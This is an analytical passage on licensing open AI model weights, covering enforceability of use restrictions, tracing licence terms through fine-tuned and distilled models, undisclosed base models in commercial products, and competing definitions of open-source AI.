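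If copyright protects weights, developers can cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer* to argue that breaking a licence condition infringes copyright, even if the user never clicked to accept the licence. But the terms in that case concerned the notices people must keep when they distribute copies, not what people may use the software for.

Henderson and Lemley explain that American courts separate conditions, which limit the permission itself, from covenants, which are promises that the owner can enforce only as a contract. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that breaking a licence term can infringe copyright only if the term is connected to the rights that copyright gives. The case concerned a program that played the game World of Warcraft automatically. Players who used it broke Blizzard's rules, but the court held that they didn't infringe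 its copyright by doing so.

A ban on disinformation looks more like Blizzard's rule than like the notice requirement in *Jacobsen*, because a user loads the weights into memory in the same way whatever they plan to generate. A developer can improve its chances by stating that users may copy the weights only for allowed purposes, but this wording may not create the missing connection with copyright. So even if copyright protects weights, someone who breaks a use policy may only have breached a contract. This is a particular problem for Meta, whose Llama 4 licence sends disputes to California.

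Whether a violation counts as copyright infringement or only as a broken promise also affects what a developer can win. For infringement, a court can order the user to stop and, if the developer registered the copyright in time, award damages within statutory limits without proof of loss. For a broken promise, the developer normally recovers only its loss, which Henderson and Lemley expect to be hard to prove. For example, if someone uses Stable Diffusion to harass a neighbour, Stability AI could prove almost no loss of its own, because the harm falls on the neighbour.

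### What counts as agreement

Without copyright, the developer needs a contract and has to show that the user agreed to it. The leading American case is *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp* (2002), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Netscape offered a free program called SmartDownload on a page with a "Download" button. The page asked users to review and agree to a licence, but this request was visible only to users who scrolled down past the button. Several users later sued Netscape, alleging that the program secretly reported their downloads, and Netscape tried to move the case to private arbitration under a clause in the licence.

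The Second Circuit, applying California law, ruled that the users had not agreed to the clause. Clicking a download button shows agreement only if the page makes clear that clicking means accepting the terms. Netscape needed reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and an unambiguous sign of agreement.

Chae and colleagues cite this case in a footnote as one that refused to enforce "clickwrap", meaning terms that a user accepts by clicking a button. This is a mistake, because SmartDownload's licence had no such button. Users did have to click "Yes" before installing Netscape's browser, and they didn't dispute that they had agreed to its licence. The court cited other cases that enforced clicked terms, and it declined to apply the browser's arbitration clause only because the clause didn't cover the complaint about SmartDownload.

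The federal appeals court for the western states reached a similar result in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014). The bookseller put a visible link to its terms on every page of its website but never asked customers to agree to them. The court held that the link alone, even when it was close to the buttons customers had to press, didn't bind a customer who had no actual knowledge of the terms.

Developers can easily meet this standard. Henderson and Lemley describe the requirements for an online contract as minimal, and note that people who download Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official repositories must now click to accept the terms. Problems arise when somebody uploads another copy, because the licence on these copies is often changed or missing.

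### When a valid contract still fails

Even a user who clicked may have a defence, called pre-emption. Federal copyright law overrides state law that creates much the same rights, and contracts come under state law. If weights have no copyright, a user can argue that the developer is using a contract to create one.

American appeals courts disagree about this argument. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the court based in Chicago enforced a ban on commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties, while copyright binds everyone. In *Genius v. Google* (2022), the court in New York held that copyright law overrode a claim by the website Genius, which had used its terms of service to forbid copying of song lyrics that it had transcribed but didn't own. In 2024 Judge William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, rejected an attempt by the social network X to stop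 another company from collecting and selling public posts, objecting that X would "entrench its own private copyright system".

Henderson and Lemley use these cases to assess the usual restrictions on models.

- Bans on training a competing model are the most likely to fail. They control copying and derivative works, as copyright does, and they restrict competition. Courts may also dislike hearing a company defend its own training on other people's writing as fair use while forbidding others to learn from its outputs.
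- Non-commercial terms have a better chance, because they resemble a demand for payment from businesses. Courts that follow *ProCD* would almost certainly uphold them.
- Bans on harmful uses are the most likely to survive. A ban on impersonating people protects their privacy and reputation, which copyright doesn't.

The ranking is sensible, though a judge who took Alsup's approach could still strike down some bans in the last group. Under this ranking, the terms that protect a developer's business are often legally weaker than those that protect the public.

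### Three utilities and one banned use

Suppose three electricity companies, Northern, Lakeside and Hillside, use the same model to run their grids, and the model's licence bans the operation of critical infrastructure. An engineer at Northern clicked to accept the licence on the developer's gated download page. Lakeside downloaded the model from an official page that named and linked to the licence but didn't require users to accept it. Hillside got the files from a mirror that showed no terms.

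| Company | If copyright protects the weights | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Northern | Contract claim, and an infringement claim if the ban is a true condition | Contract claim |
| Lakeside | Infringement claim if the ban is a true condition; contract claim if Lakeside had notice | Contract claim if Lakeside had notice |
| Hillside | Infringement claim for copying without permission | Probably no claim |

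Northern is in the weakest position because it cannot dispute that somebody accepted the licence. It can still dispute whether its engineer had authority to do so, whether grid scheduling counts as "operation", and whether federal law overrides the contract.

Lakeside will argue that it is in the same position as the SmartDownload users. The comparison is only partly fair, because the ruling concerned consumers who were offered a free program at the click of a button, and Lakeside is a business with engineers who read model pages. The Second Circuit also distinguished an earlier case in which a company took information from a database every day, knowing that the owner's terms prohibited this. If Lakeside's lawyers reviewed the model's licence before launch, their memo would be good evidence of notice.

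Hillside's position depends most on whether copyright protects the weights. If it does, Hillside copied them without any permission it can point to, and ignorance is no defence to infringement. If it doesn't, Hillside resembles Michael Fagan, one of the people who sued Netscape. He said he had got SmartDownload from an unrelated website that showed no licence terms. The court didn't need to decide whether this was true, because even Netscape's own page gave too little notice to bind him.

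The developer could send Hillside the licence and demand that it comply. But if no copyright exists, Hillside can already lawfully use the files it has, so it has no reason to accept new terms. Ignoring the demand wouldn't normally create a contract.

A utility would still be unwise to look for a mirror. A company that found one after reading the official terms would have had notice of them, and its search would look bad in court. Asking the developer is safer, and Meta specifically invites such requests from government agencies and researchers.

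### Lawsuits, and the reported military use of Llama

In December 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. Yet people had widely used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the terms of almost all such models would prohibit. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued operators of websites offering such images under California's law on unfair business practices, which a public prosecutor can enforce without any model licence.

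Cost doesn't fully explain the developers' inaction, since some are among the world's largest companies. Henderson and Lemley suggest that the developers fear losing. A company that trained its model on other people's websites, perhaps against their terms, makes an unsympathetic plaintiff when suing over a breach of its own. A defeat could also weaken terms of service generally. Meta has particular reason to worry, because it uses its terms to fight companies that scrape Facebook and Instagram.

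In the best-known reported violation, researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work, according to November 2024 news reports based on the researchers' own academic papers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation as evidence that licence terms are hard to enforce, since Meta's terms explicitly prohibited military use.

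Meta had several possible responses, all of them weak. It could declare the use unauthorised and end the researchers' licence, but they would keep the files. It could reject their later download requests, but they could use a mirror. If they published their model, Meta could ask the hosting site to remove it. It could sue in California, but it would have to show that the court had jurisdiction over a foreign military body and then collect any damages. In China, it would have to persuade a court to rule against the country's own armed forces over weights that may not be protected by copyright. Public criticism was probably the only response with any effect, and there is no sign that it made the researchers give up the model.

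### The case for use restrictions, and the case against

Chae and colleagues argue that a use policy can set shared standards even when nobody can enforce it in court. They propose reminders and acknowledgements at the point of download, reports of misuse from other users, and rewards for developers with good records. They also want hosting sites to remove models that people repeatedly misuse, which a site can do under its own rules without settling whether copyright protects weights. A clear ban in the licence makes that decision easier to justify. A takedown request under copyright law is weaker. Henderson and Lemley note that Meta eventually gave up its takedown requests for the leaked LLaMA model as copies spread and recipients contested the requests.

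Use restrictions also influence large firms, which will usually avoid a banned use rather than test the ban in court, and may need the developer's goodwill for support or the next model. Meta's ban on using Llama to run power grids will probably keep the model out of most Western control rooms, whatever a court might decide.

Critics reply, as they do about gates, that the restrictions mainly affect people who were already careful. A hospital's lawyers may turn down a useful tool because of a loosely worded ban on medical advice, but someone who makes abusive images won't read the licence. Henderson and Lemley add that such terms can discourage honest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once threatened in its terms to "come find" users who knowingly infringed someone else's rights and cost the company money. Researchers were testing at the time whether its model reproduced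 copyrighted pictures, and the company dropped the wording after they complained. Private companies also write these rules without public debate, so one model's licence may allow a use that another's forbids.

Another worry is that governments will treat the terms as a substitute for law. When a US agency asked in 2024 whether open models could harm fairness in areas such as health care and housing, Meta listed its Llama 2 policy among its safeguards. California has gone further with its AI Transparency Act, which requires certain developers of generative AI to include hidden markers in the content their systems produce. If they license a system to others, the contract must oblige the licensee to keep this function. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled it must withdraw the licence within 96 hours.

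That arrangement suits a custom licence better than Apache 2.0, which imposes no such duty and can't be withdrawn. However, the Act itself requires licensees to stop using a system once the developer has revoked the licence. Because this duty is statutory, it doesn't depend on whether copyright protects the weights, though someone who got the files from a mirror may not count as a licensee.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI are harmful and ban those for everyone. This is the better approach to serious harm, because a statute applies to anonymous users and people who download the weights from a mirror as much as to a company that clicked to accept the licence. Licence terms are still useful because legislatures are slow, and a developer can ban a dangerous use on the day it releases a model. Licence bans are most likely to help when they are narrow,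 cover conduct that most people already condemn, and are aimed at companies that can be found. A vague ban on "inappropriate" uses will worry those companies without making clear what they should avoid.

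## Tracing the terms through derivative models

A company that intends to follow a model's licence can still overlook it, because the copy it downloads may come from someone who fine-tuned or compressed the original and labelled the result with a different licence. The company then has to find out whose terms apply.

### What a new label can't do

A publisher can't grant rights it doesn't hold. If a developer fine-tunes Llama 3.1 and uploads the result under `apache-2.0`, that licence covers at most the developer's changes. The rest still comes from Meta, which lets people copy it only under the Llama licence and gives them no right to sublicense. Anyone who downloads the model therefore also needs Meta's permission, which comes with the use policy, the user limit and the naming rule.

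Someone who saw only the Apache label might argue that they never agreed to Meta's terms, but that defence works only if copyright doesn't protect the weights. A business can seldom rely on it, because the model's name or card usually mentions Llama, which gives the business reason to look up Meta's terms.

A developer can lawfully publish a modified model under a new licence if the original licence permits it, as Apache 2.0 does. They can, for example, fine-tune an Apache-licensed Qwen model and publish it under MIT, as long as they keep the Apache text and notices with it. Some fine-tunes are small add-on files, called adapters, that hold only the changes. An adapter's author has more freedom to choose its licence, but the adapter works only with the base model, whose licence still applies.

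Licence labels on datasets have the same limit. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label, according to *Don't Trust the Label*. The books' authors had not given permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026.

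### How to trace the terms

1. *Find the base model.* The card's metadata has a field for it, and the Hub displays the result as a "model tree". If the field is empty, look in the configuration file, which may name the model that the uploader started from. Then look for the base model's own base, and continue until you reach a model that somebody trained from scratch.
2. *Read each base model's licence at the version used.* A fine-tune of Llama 3 and a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 come with different rules on outputs, so the family name isn't enough.
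3. *Check for merging.* A merge combines the weights of several models, and the terms of every parent apply to the result. If one parent's licence forbids further restrictions, as the GNU General Public License does, and another's bans certain uses, nobody can publish the merge without breaking one of them.
4. *Check for distillation.* If the developer trained the model on another model's answers, read the terms of that "teacher" model too. The teacher's weights aren't in the new model, so a ban on training usually binds only someone who agreed to it.
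5. *Check the declared training data.* Open the page of each dataset in the metadata and note its licence, or the lack of one.
6. *Compare the result with the label.* The user has to satisfy all the terms at once. If the label is looser than the terms of a base model, follow the base model's terms. If two sets of terms conflict, ask the owners or choose another model.

These checks depend on what developers disclose. Chae and colleagues describe a "hidden heritage" problem, in which developers use other models' outputs but rarely report this in any standard form. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) and found that more than half of the entries for licence and for method of reuse were empty.

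Their paper also shows how a configuration file can help identify the model that another was built from. The file for a chatbot called rockchatbot lists `microsoft/DialoGPT-small` as the chatbot's source model. It also gives the model type, `gpt2`, but this is weaker evidence because a developer can copy a published design and train new weights from scratch.

Ajibode and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from configuration files and tags, which raised the number of licence chains they could trace from 60,965 to 131,356. The share of licence patterns with a conflict rose only from 34.8 to 36.8 per cent. The most common conflict, at 40.4 per cent in the completed data, was a non-commercial model whose descendant had a licence allowing commercial use. A predicted licence is a guess at what the uploader would have entered, so it doesn't give anybody permission, but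 it can help a company decide which models to check by hand.

### A DeepSeek model on a Llama base

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six smaller models fine-tuned on 800,000 samples curated with R1. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, a repackaged copy of one of the smaller models, includes DeepSeek's model card, which lists the base models and their licences.

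| DeepSeek-R1-Distill model | Base model | Base model's licence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math, same sizes | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-14B and Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5, same sizes | Apache 2.0 |
| Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 |
| Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Llama 3.3 |

Someone who finds Unsloth's copy of DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B has to go back two steps to reach Meta's original model. The copy's model tree lists DeepSeek's model as the base, and DeepSeek's card lists Meta's. The teacher's terms cause no difficulty, because R1 has an MIT licence and DeepSeek says in its release note that people may use its outputs for distillation. The card names no training dataset, so the remaining terms to consider are the MIT label on the model and Meta's licence on its base.

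DeepSeek's card says that the weights are under the MIT licence and that the Llama-based models are "originally licensed under" Meta's licences. "Originally" suggests that the MIT licence replaced Meta's terms, which DeepSeek had no power to replace. Chae and colleagues correctly conclude that both the MIT licence and the base model's terms apply. On the day of release, Willison (2025) doubted in *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B* that the MIT licence was compatible with Meta's.

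DeepSeek doesn't appear to have met Meta's conditions itself. Meta's naming rule requires the model's name to begin with "Llama", but it begins with "DeepSeek". About a month after the release, DeepSeek's page for the 70B model had the label `mit` and a one-kilobyte LICENSE file, about the length of the MIT text and far too short to contain Meta's agreement.

NVIDIA's listing of the smaller model, *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b*, is better because it names both licences and includes "Built with Llama". However, it wrongly gives the base as the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, while DeepSeek's card gives the plain version. The mistake is harmless here because both versions have the same licence, but it is a reason to check the developer's own card.

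The licence information can disappear in the next derivative. The user wsdsb111 uploaded a converted copy of the 8B model whose 24-byte README contains only the label `mit`. The word "Llama" in the title is the only clue to Meta's terms.

A firm that ships the 8B model in an app should include DeepSeek's MIT notice, a copy of the Llama 3.1 agreement and Meta's "Notice" file, display "Built with Llama", and follow Meta's use policy. If it trains the model further and publishes the result, the new name must begin with "Llama". For the 70B model, the notice must refer to the Llama 3.3 licence, using the line given in Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*. The user limit also depends on the base model, and is based on user numbers in the month before Meta released that version, not the month before DeepSeek released its own.

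### all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and its 21 datasets

The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns sentences into lists of numbers that a search program can compare. It is labelled Apache 2.0, and 1,656 applications in the sample for *Don't Trust the Label* load it. Its base is a shortened version of Microsoft's MiniLM, which has an MIT licence, so the weights themselves pose no licence conflict if the notices are included.

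The training data is harder to clear. The model's metadata declares 21 datasets, of which nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms, which require anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence. The model's Apache label doesn't show either fact. A dataset's page on the Hub may not list all the terms either. For example, one of the 21 is MS MARCO, a set of search questions, which Microsoft's website limits to non-commercial research.

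*Don't Trust the Label* treats this model as a case of licence laundering, in which rights and obligations disappear or change as material moves downstream. That describes the labels fairly, but a company using the model isn't necessarily infringing anything. The share-alike terms matter only to someone who publishes the weights, and only if trained weights count as an adaptation of the data, which no court has settled. The nine unlicensed datasets are mainly a problem for whoever copied them to train the model. A company that downloads the weights doesn't copy the datasets unless the weights contain recognisable parts of them, and this model, with about 22 million parameters, is too small to store much text.

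Most companies could reasonably use it and keep a record of the 21 datasets. A company that promises its customers that it holds clear rights to all training data shouldn't use it, because doing so would break that promise.

### The licence-laundering study

*Don't Trust the Label*, published in July 2026 by the research group that had audited missing licence texts, examines how often licence terms carry over from a dataset, through a model, to an application. The researchers built 294,012 such chains by much the same method as in that audit and read each item's licence label.

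They then removed models that serve only as a base for others and that no application loads directly, which left 264,431 chains. Removing chains with a licence name they couldn't classify left 232,270, covering 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. They sorted the licences into seven categories, including permissive, share-alike, machine-learning licences (such as OpenRAIL and Llama's), licences with non-commercial or no-derivatives terms, and "unknown".

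Of the 232,270 chains, 62.3 per cent pass through at least one item with no declared licence. When a dataset had no declared licence, the model had a definite licence label in 88.8 per cent of cases. The top tenth of unlicensed datasets produced 89.5 per cent of these changes from no licence to a definite one. They include ImageNet-1K, a collection of pictures that reaches 1,709 applications through 243 models.

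The 62.3 per cent figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted the label `other` as unknown, which can stand for any licence without a code. ImageNet itself has access terms that limit researchers to non-commercial research and education. Such terms are different from a missing licence, though worse for a company.

The other 87,639 chains have a known licence at all three points, and 37.5 per cent of them lose at least one licence category between dataset and application. Permissive terms remain in 95.1 per cent of cases, but every category that imposes substantial obligations remains in less than 7 per cent. Share-alike terms, for example, reach the application in 739 of 15,678 chains. Machine-learning licences pass from dataset to model in 55.8 per cent of cases, but from model to application in only 4.2 per cent. Of 321 licensed applications that use StarCoder, a code-writing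 model with a responsible AI licence, 314 have dropped that category.

These figures track labels, not legal effect, which matters most for the last step. An application's label normally covers only its own code, so an MIT label on a program that loads StarCoder doesn't change StarCoder's licence. But someone who reads only the program's GitHub page won't learn about StarCoder's banned uses. The 95.1 per cent figure has a similar weakness, because it doesn't distinguish developers who chose MIT out of habit from those who deliberately carried the terms forward.

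The study also covers only the 7.1 per cent of models that declare their training data. The researchers say the effect of this selection is unclear, because developers who disclose their data may be either more careful or less careful than others. Each chain has only one model, so the study doesn't measure how often a Llama fine-tune ends up with an Apache label. The licence chains that Ajibode and colleagues traced are better evidence for that.

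The researchers advise practitioners to check the licences of a model's declared datasets and to treat missing declarations as a risk. They add that publishers should fill in the existing dataset field. They suggest that rights holders back up a licence with a contract or a download gate, though a gate doesn't cover relabelled copies on other pages.

### Products that didn't name their base model

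In 2025 and 2026 several companies presented a model as their own work and then faced questions about its origin. The licences involved required less than many critics assumed.

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that the developer Fynn intercepted the editor's network traffic and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake, and the company promised to name the base model next time.

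Kimi K2.5 has a modified MIT licence. A comment in the discussion thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model* quotes the added clause, which requires commercial products above the K2 licence's user and revenue thresholds to display "Kimi K2.5" on their interface. Lee Robinson, an executive at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing used to build Composer 2 came from the Kimi base. That share doesn't affect the duty, because the clause covers derivative works of any kind. Cursor had announced more than $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025, or over $80 million a month, well above the $20 million threshold.

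Under the public licence alone, Cursor should therefore have displayed the name. But Moonshot AI congratulated Cursor and said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that it used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership". That agreement may have replaced the display rule, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor broke the terms that applied to it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base and explains the choice, but a credit in a report wouldn't satisfy a rule about the interface.

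The Japanese company Rakuten (2026) released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March 2026, as part of a government-backed project, and called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model. Its model card has an Apache 2.0 label and credits "the open-source community" without naming DeepSeek. According to Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), developers found `deepseek_v3` in the configuration file within hours. Rakuten's model is also the same size as DeepSeek's, with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active at a time.

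The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC reports that Rakuten had removed DeepSeek's MIT licence file and, after the criticism, added a NOTICE file. The MIT licence allowed Rakuten to put its own work under Apache 2.0 but required it to keep DeepSeek's notice and permission text in every copy. The complaint about the announcement concerned honesty, and only the missing file was a licensing issue, because the licence didn't require Rakuten to credit DeepSeek in the press release.

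In September 2026, HUMAIN, a company set up by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced HUMAIN M3 as a "100% Saudi Model". Huxiu reports that commenters noticed its name ending and parameter counts matched those of MiniMax M3, and that Sultan Alfaifi, who had made the announcement, then confirmed that HUMAIN had built on MiniMax's model. MiniMax's public licence requires commercial users to include a credit line and, above a revenue threshold, to get written authorisation. Unless the two companies had agreed on other terms, a general statement that HUMAIN had used the model wouldn't meet these requirements.

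Such accusations can also be wrong. On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, head of the South Korean company Psionic AI, claimed that its competitor Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko relied on a 96.8 per cent similarity between some of the models' layer-normalisation parameters. These parameters keep signals inside a network at a steady scale. They are a tiny part of a model and can look alike in unrelated models. The main rule at stake was a government competition's requirement that entrants train from scratch.

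Upstage held a public session the next day and showed the model's training records. The dispute ended with an official apology, according to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends*. A smaller licensing complaint concerned Apache-licensed code from Hugging Face that Upstage had reused in the software for running its model. Digital Today reports that Upstage corrected the attribution.

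## Judging whether a release counts as open

Developers make disputed claims about how open their models are. Meta repeatedly described Llama as open source, although its licence excludes some companies and uses. Google's terms for Gemma were also restrictive, but Google made clear that they didn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, according to RedMonk's *The Narrows Bridge* (2024).

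Critics call claims like Meta's *openwashing*, which means promoting a model as open when its licence restricts users or its developer withholds most of what went into it. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of it to honest confusion, because many developers don't realise that open-source licences suit code better than weights. Whether or not the label is deliberately misleading, a company that reads "open source" may not check the licence for a limit on user numbers, and a researcher may expect training data that nobody has published.

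The competing definitions test different things, so a release can pass one and fail another.

### Can the public download the weights?

In ordinary use, "open weights" requires only that the weights can be downloaded. Llama 4 qualifies, as does a model whose licence bans all commercial use. White and colleagues consider "open-weight" the more accurate term for most models that companies promote as open source.

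The G7 governments use "open weights" more narrowly. In May 2026 their digital ministers approved a non-binding set of labels, in which "Open Weights AI" means a model with an open-source licence and "Weights Available AI" means one whose licence restricts use. Llama 4 isn't an open-weights model under these labels, so it helps to check which sense a writer means.

### May anyone use them for any purpose?

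The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006), or OSD, has ten criteria, nearly all about the licence. Four of them are enough to decide most cases involving models.

- Criterion 1 forbids a royalty or fee for selling the software as part of a larger package.
- Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against any person or group.
- Criterion 6 forbids restrictions on a field of use, such as business or genetic research.
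- Criterion 7 gives the same rights to everyone who receives a copy, without a further licence.

Llama 4's licence fails criterion 5 because of its user limit and its European exclusion, and criterion 6 because of its banned uses. Its rule that other people's work must carry the Llama name also fits poorly with criterion 4, which lets a licence require a modified version to carry a different name so that users know who is responsible for it.

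The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains that a licence may warn users about export restrictions but may not include them as terms. Meta's licence for DINOv3 requires the user not to be a target of trade controls. That requirement alone would make it fail criterion 5, even where the law already imposes the same limit.

Kimi K2's licence, which requires large products to credit the model, is harder to classify. RedMonk is probably right that such "Modified MIT" terms aren't open source, because the extra requirement applies only to large businesses and criterion 10 of the Open Source Definition rules out terms that depend on a style of interface.

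Apache 2.0 and MIT are on the Initiative's list of approved licences, so nobody needs to go through the criteria for them.

### Has the developer supplied what others need to change the model?

Criterion 2 of the Open Source Definition (OSD) requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, it was unclear what that form was for a trained model when the Initiative turned to AI. The Initiative worked out an answer with volunteers and published the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) 1.0 in October 2024.

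Under OSAID, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and to use it without asking permission. The Open Source Initiative requires the developer to provide

- the parameters, on terms that the Initiative approves;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under an approved licence;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

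The data information must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list the data that is publicly available or supplied by third parties, including for a fee, and where to get it. These rules apply even to a developer who releases only weights, so an Apache licence alone doesn't make the weights "open source weights" under OSAID.

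The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) doesn't list the training data itself among the things a developer must provide, but the Open Source Initiative's FAQ says that some of it "must be shared". The FAQ divides training data into four classes: data that anyone may copy and reshare, data that the public can inspect, data that people can obtain (perhaps for money), and data that nobody may share. The requirement to share applies to the first class. Suppose a laboratory could lawfully publish a filtered collection of public-domain books, but keeps it private for competitive reasons and publishes a full description instead. It seems to comply with the text of OSAID but not with the FAQ.

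### How complete is the release?

The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues developed under the Linux Foundation, grades releases using three classes. It separates *openness*, which depends on the licence for each component, from *completeness*, which depends on how many of the 17 components the developer released.

- Class III (Open Model) needs the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card.
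- Class II (Open Tooling) adds the training, inference and evaluation code, and the evaluation data.
- Class I (Open Science) adds a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, training logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

A component counts only if it has an open licence. If the weights' licence restricts use, the model gets no class, no matter what else its developer published. Training datasets are the exception and may have any licence or none, so a developer could reach Class I with datasets that nobody else has clear permission to copy.

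The Initiative's definition, OSAID, took 11 components from the framework, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). OSAID's data information requirement is much stricter than the framework's Class III, which requires only a summary of the data, but less strict than Class I, which requires the datasets themselves.

Of the G7's two highest labels, "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires the full training data. "Open Source AI" lets a developer provide data information instead, but only for data that is legally or technically impossible to share. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped to draft the labels, acknowledges that this exception is narrower than OSAID's. The laboratory with the private book collection would not qualify for it.

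### Four releases compared

Llama 4 Scout has a community licence. Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from its larger Muse model, has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026). BLOOM has a responsible AI licence. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025.

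| Test | Llama 4 Scout | Muse Glimmer | BLOOM | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public can download the weights | Yes, if Meta approves the request | Yes | Yes | Yes, after accepting a use policy |
| Licence meets the OSD | No: user limit, EU exclusion, banned uses | Yes | No: banned uses | Yes |
| Release meets OSAID | No: licence, training code, data information | Almost certainly not: training code, data information | No: licence | Yes, if the gate is acceptable |
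| Model Openness Framework | No class | Class III at best | No class | Probably Class I |
| G7 label | Weights Available | Open Weights | Weights Available | Open Source AI, perhaps with Open Data |

Muse Glimmer fails OSAID because Meta has not disclosed enough about its training, while BLOOM fails because of its licence. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomes the model's "clean" Apache licence as an improvement on Llama's, and the licence is what matters to a company building a product. To meet OSAID, Meta would also have to publish its training code and describe the training data, including whatever came from the larger Muse model. BLOOM's developers disclosed far more of their process, and the Initiative's volunteers thought it would probably pass with a different licence. A researcher studying how training data affects a model would learn more from BLOOM, even though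 a hospital might have to avoid it because of the licence.

EPFL's *Apertus* lists the training code, dataset documentation, and weights with intermediate checkpoints, all under a permissive licence. The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses each part of a release separately, records that the developers released the base model's training data. The remaining doubt about whether Apertus counts as open concerns its gated download.

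### What the leading releases lack

None of the sixteen prominent releases that Mozilla analysed comes with the data recipe that the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) requires. Mozilla prints the ten criteria of the Open Source Definition (OSD) with this finding, but none of those criteria covers training data, so a model in its table can have a fully open-source licence and still lack the recipe.

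RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* classifies 68 models that the firm tracked in June 2026. Of these, 28 were closed, and the G7 labels put 20 of the rest in Weights Available and 20 in Open Weights. None reached either open-source label, though some came close. IBM published detailed training documentation without the code, and DeepSeek published some of its training code but not the whole pipeline.

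Both counts found none because they covered prominent models. RedMonk left out OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Both come with data, code and weights, but RedMonk didn't consider them competitive with the others. When volunteers tested the draft OSAID, five models passed: OLMo, Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Mixtral had an Apache 2.0 licence, so it must have failed because parts of the release were missing. The Initiative stresses that these results are not certifications.

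OSAID is therefore achievable, but the developers of the most widely used models don't try to meet it. They have little commercial reason to, since Longpre and colleagues found that downloads have shifted towards models that don't disclose their training data. Developers are more willing to use open licences. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's report had a licence the Initiative approves.

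Nobody checks a developer's claim to meet OSAID. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* argues that the definition needs a compliance process that covers individual systems as well as licences. The Initiative says it will review only legal documents, as it does for software. Under the Model Openness Framework, developers list a release's components and work out its class themselves. A buyer who needs a release to meet OSAID therefore has to look for the training code and the data description.

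### Must the training data be public?

The Initiative defends its compromise mainly by arguing that training data is not the model's source code. People wrote the Linux kernel line by line, and anyone can reliably rebuild it from the source. A language model acquires its behaviour in training, and even its developer may struggle to repeat the process exactly. The volunteers who helped with OSAID judged that, for modifying a system, the training and data-processing code was more important than the data.

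The other defence of not requiring developers to release all their training data is legal. European copyright exceptions allow developers to train on protected works but not to republish them, as an article on All Things Open explains. Privacy law can forbid a hospital to publish the patient records used to train a diagnostic model. The Open Source Initiative fears that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, while closed competitors trained on everything. Mozilla accepts the compromise for a similar reason, and is working with EleutherAI to make open datasets more common.

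Critics reply that nobody can independently reproduce a model without its data. The Free Software Foundation, whose definition of free software supplied OSAID's four freedoms, takes the stricter view. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) quote its position that an application with a model trained on personal medical data would be "nonfree" as a whole, but that using it could be "ethically excusable". This answers the hospital example well, because a hospital can have sound reasons to use a model without anyone having to call it free.

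In the same slides, Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, another free-software charity, doubts that anyone yet knows whether respecting users' rights requires public training sets. He expects a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

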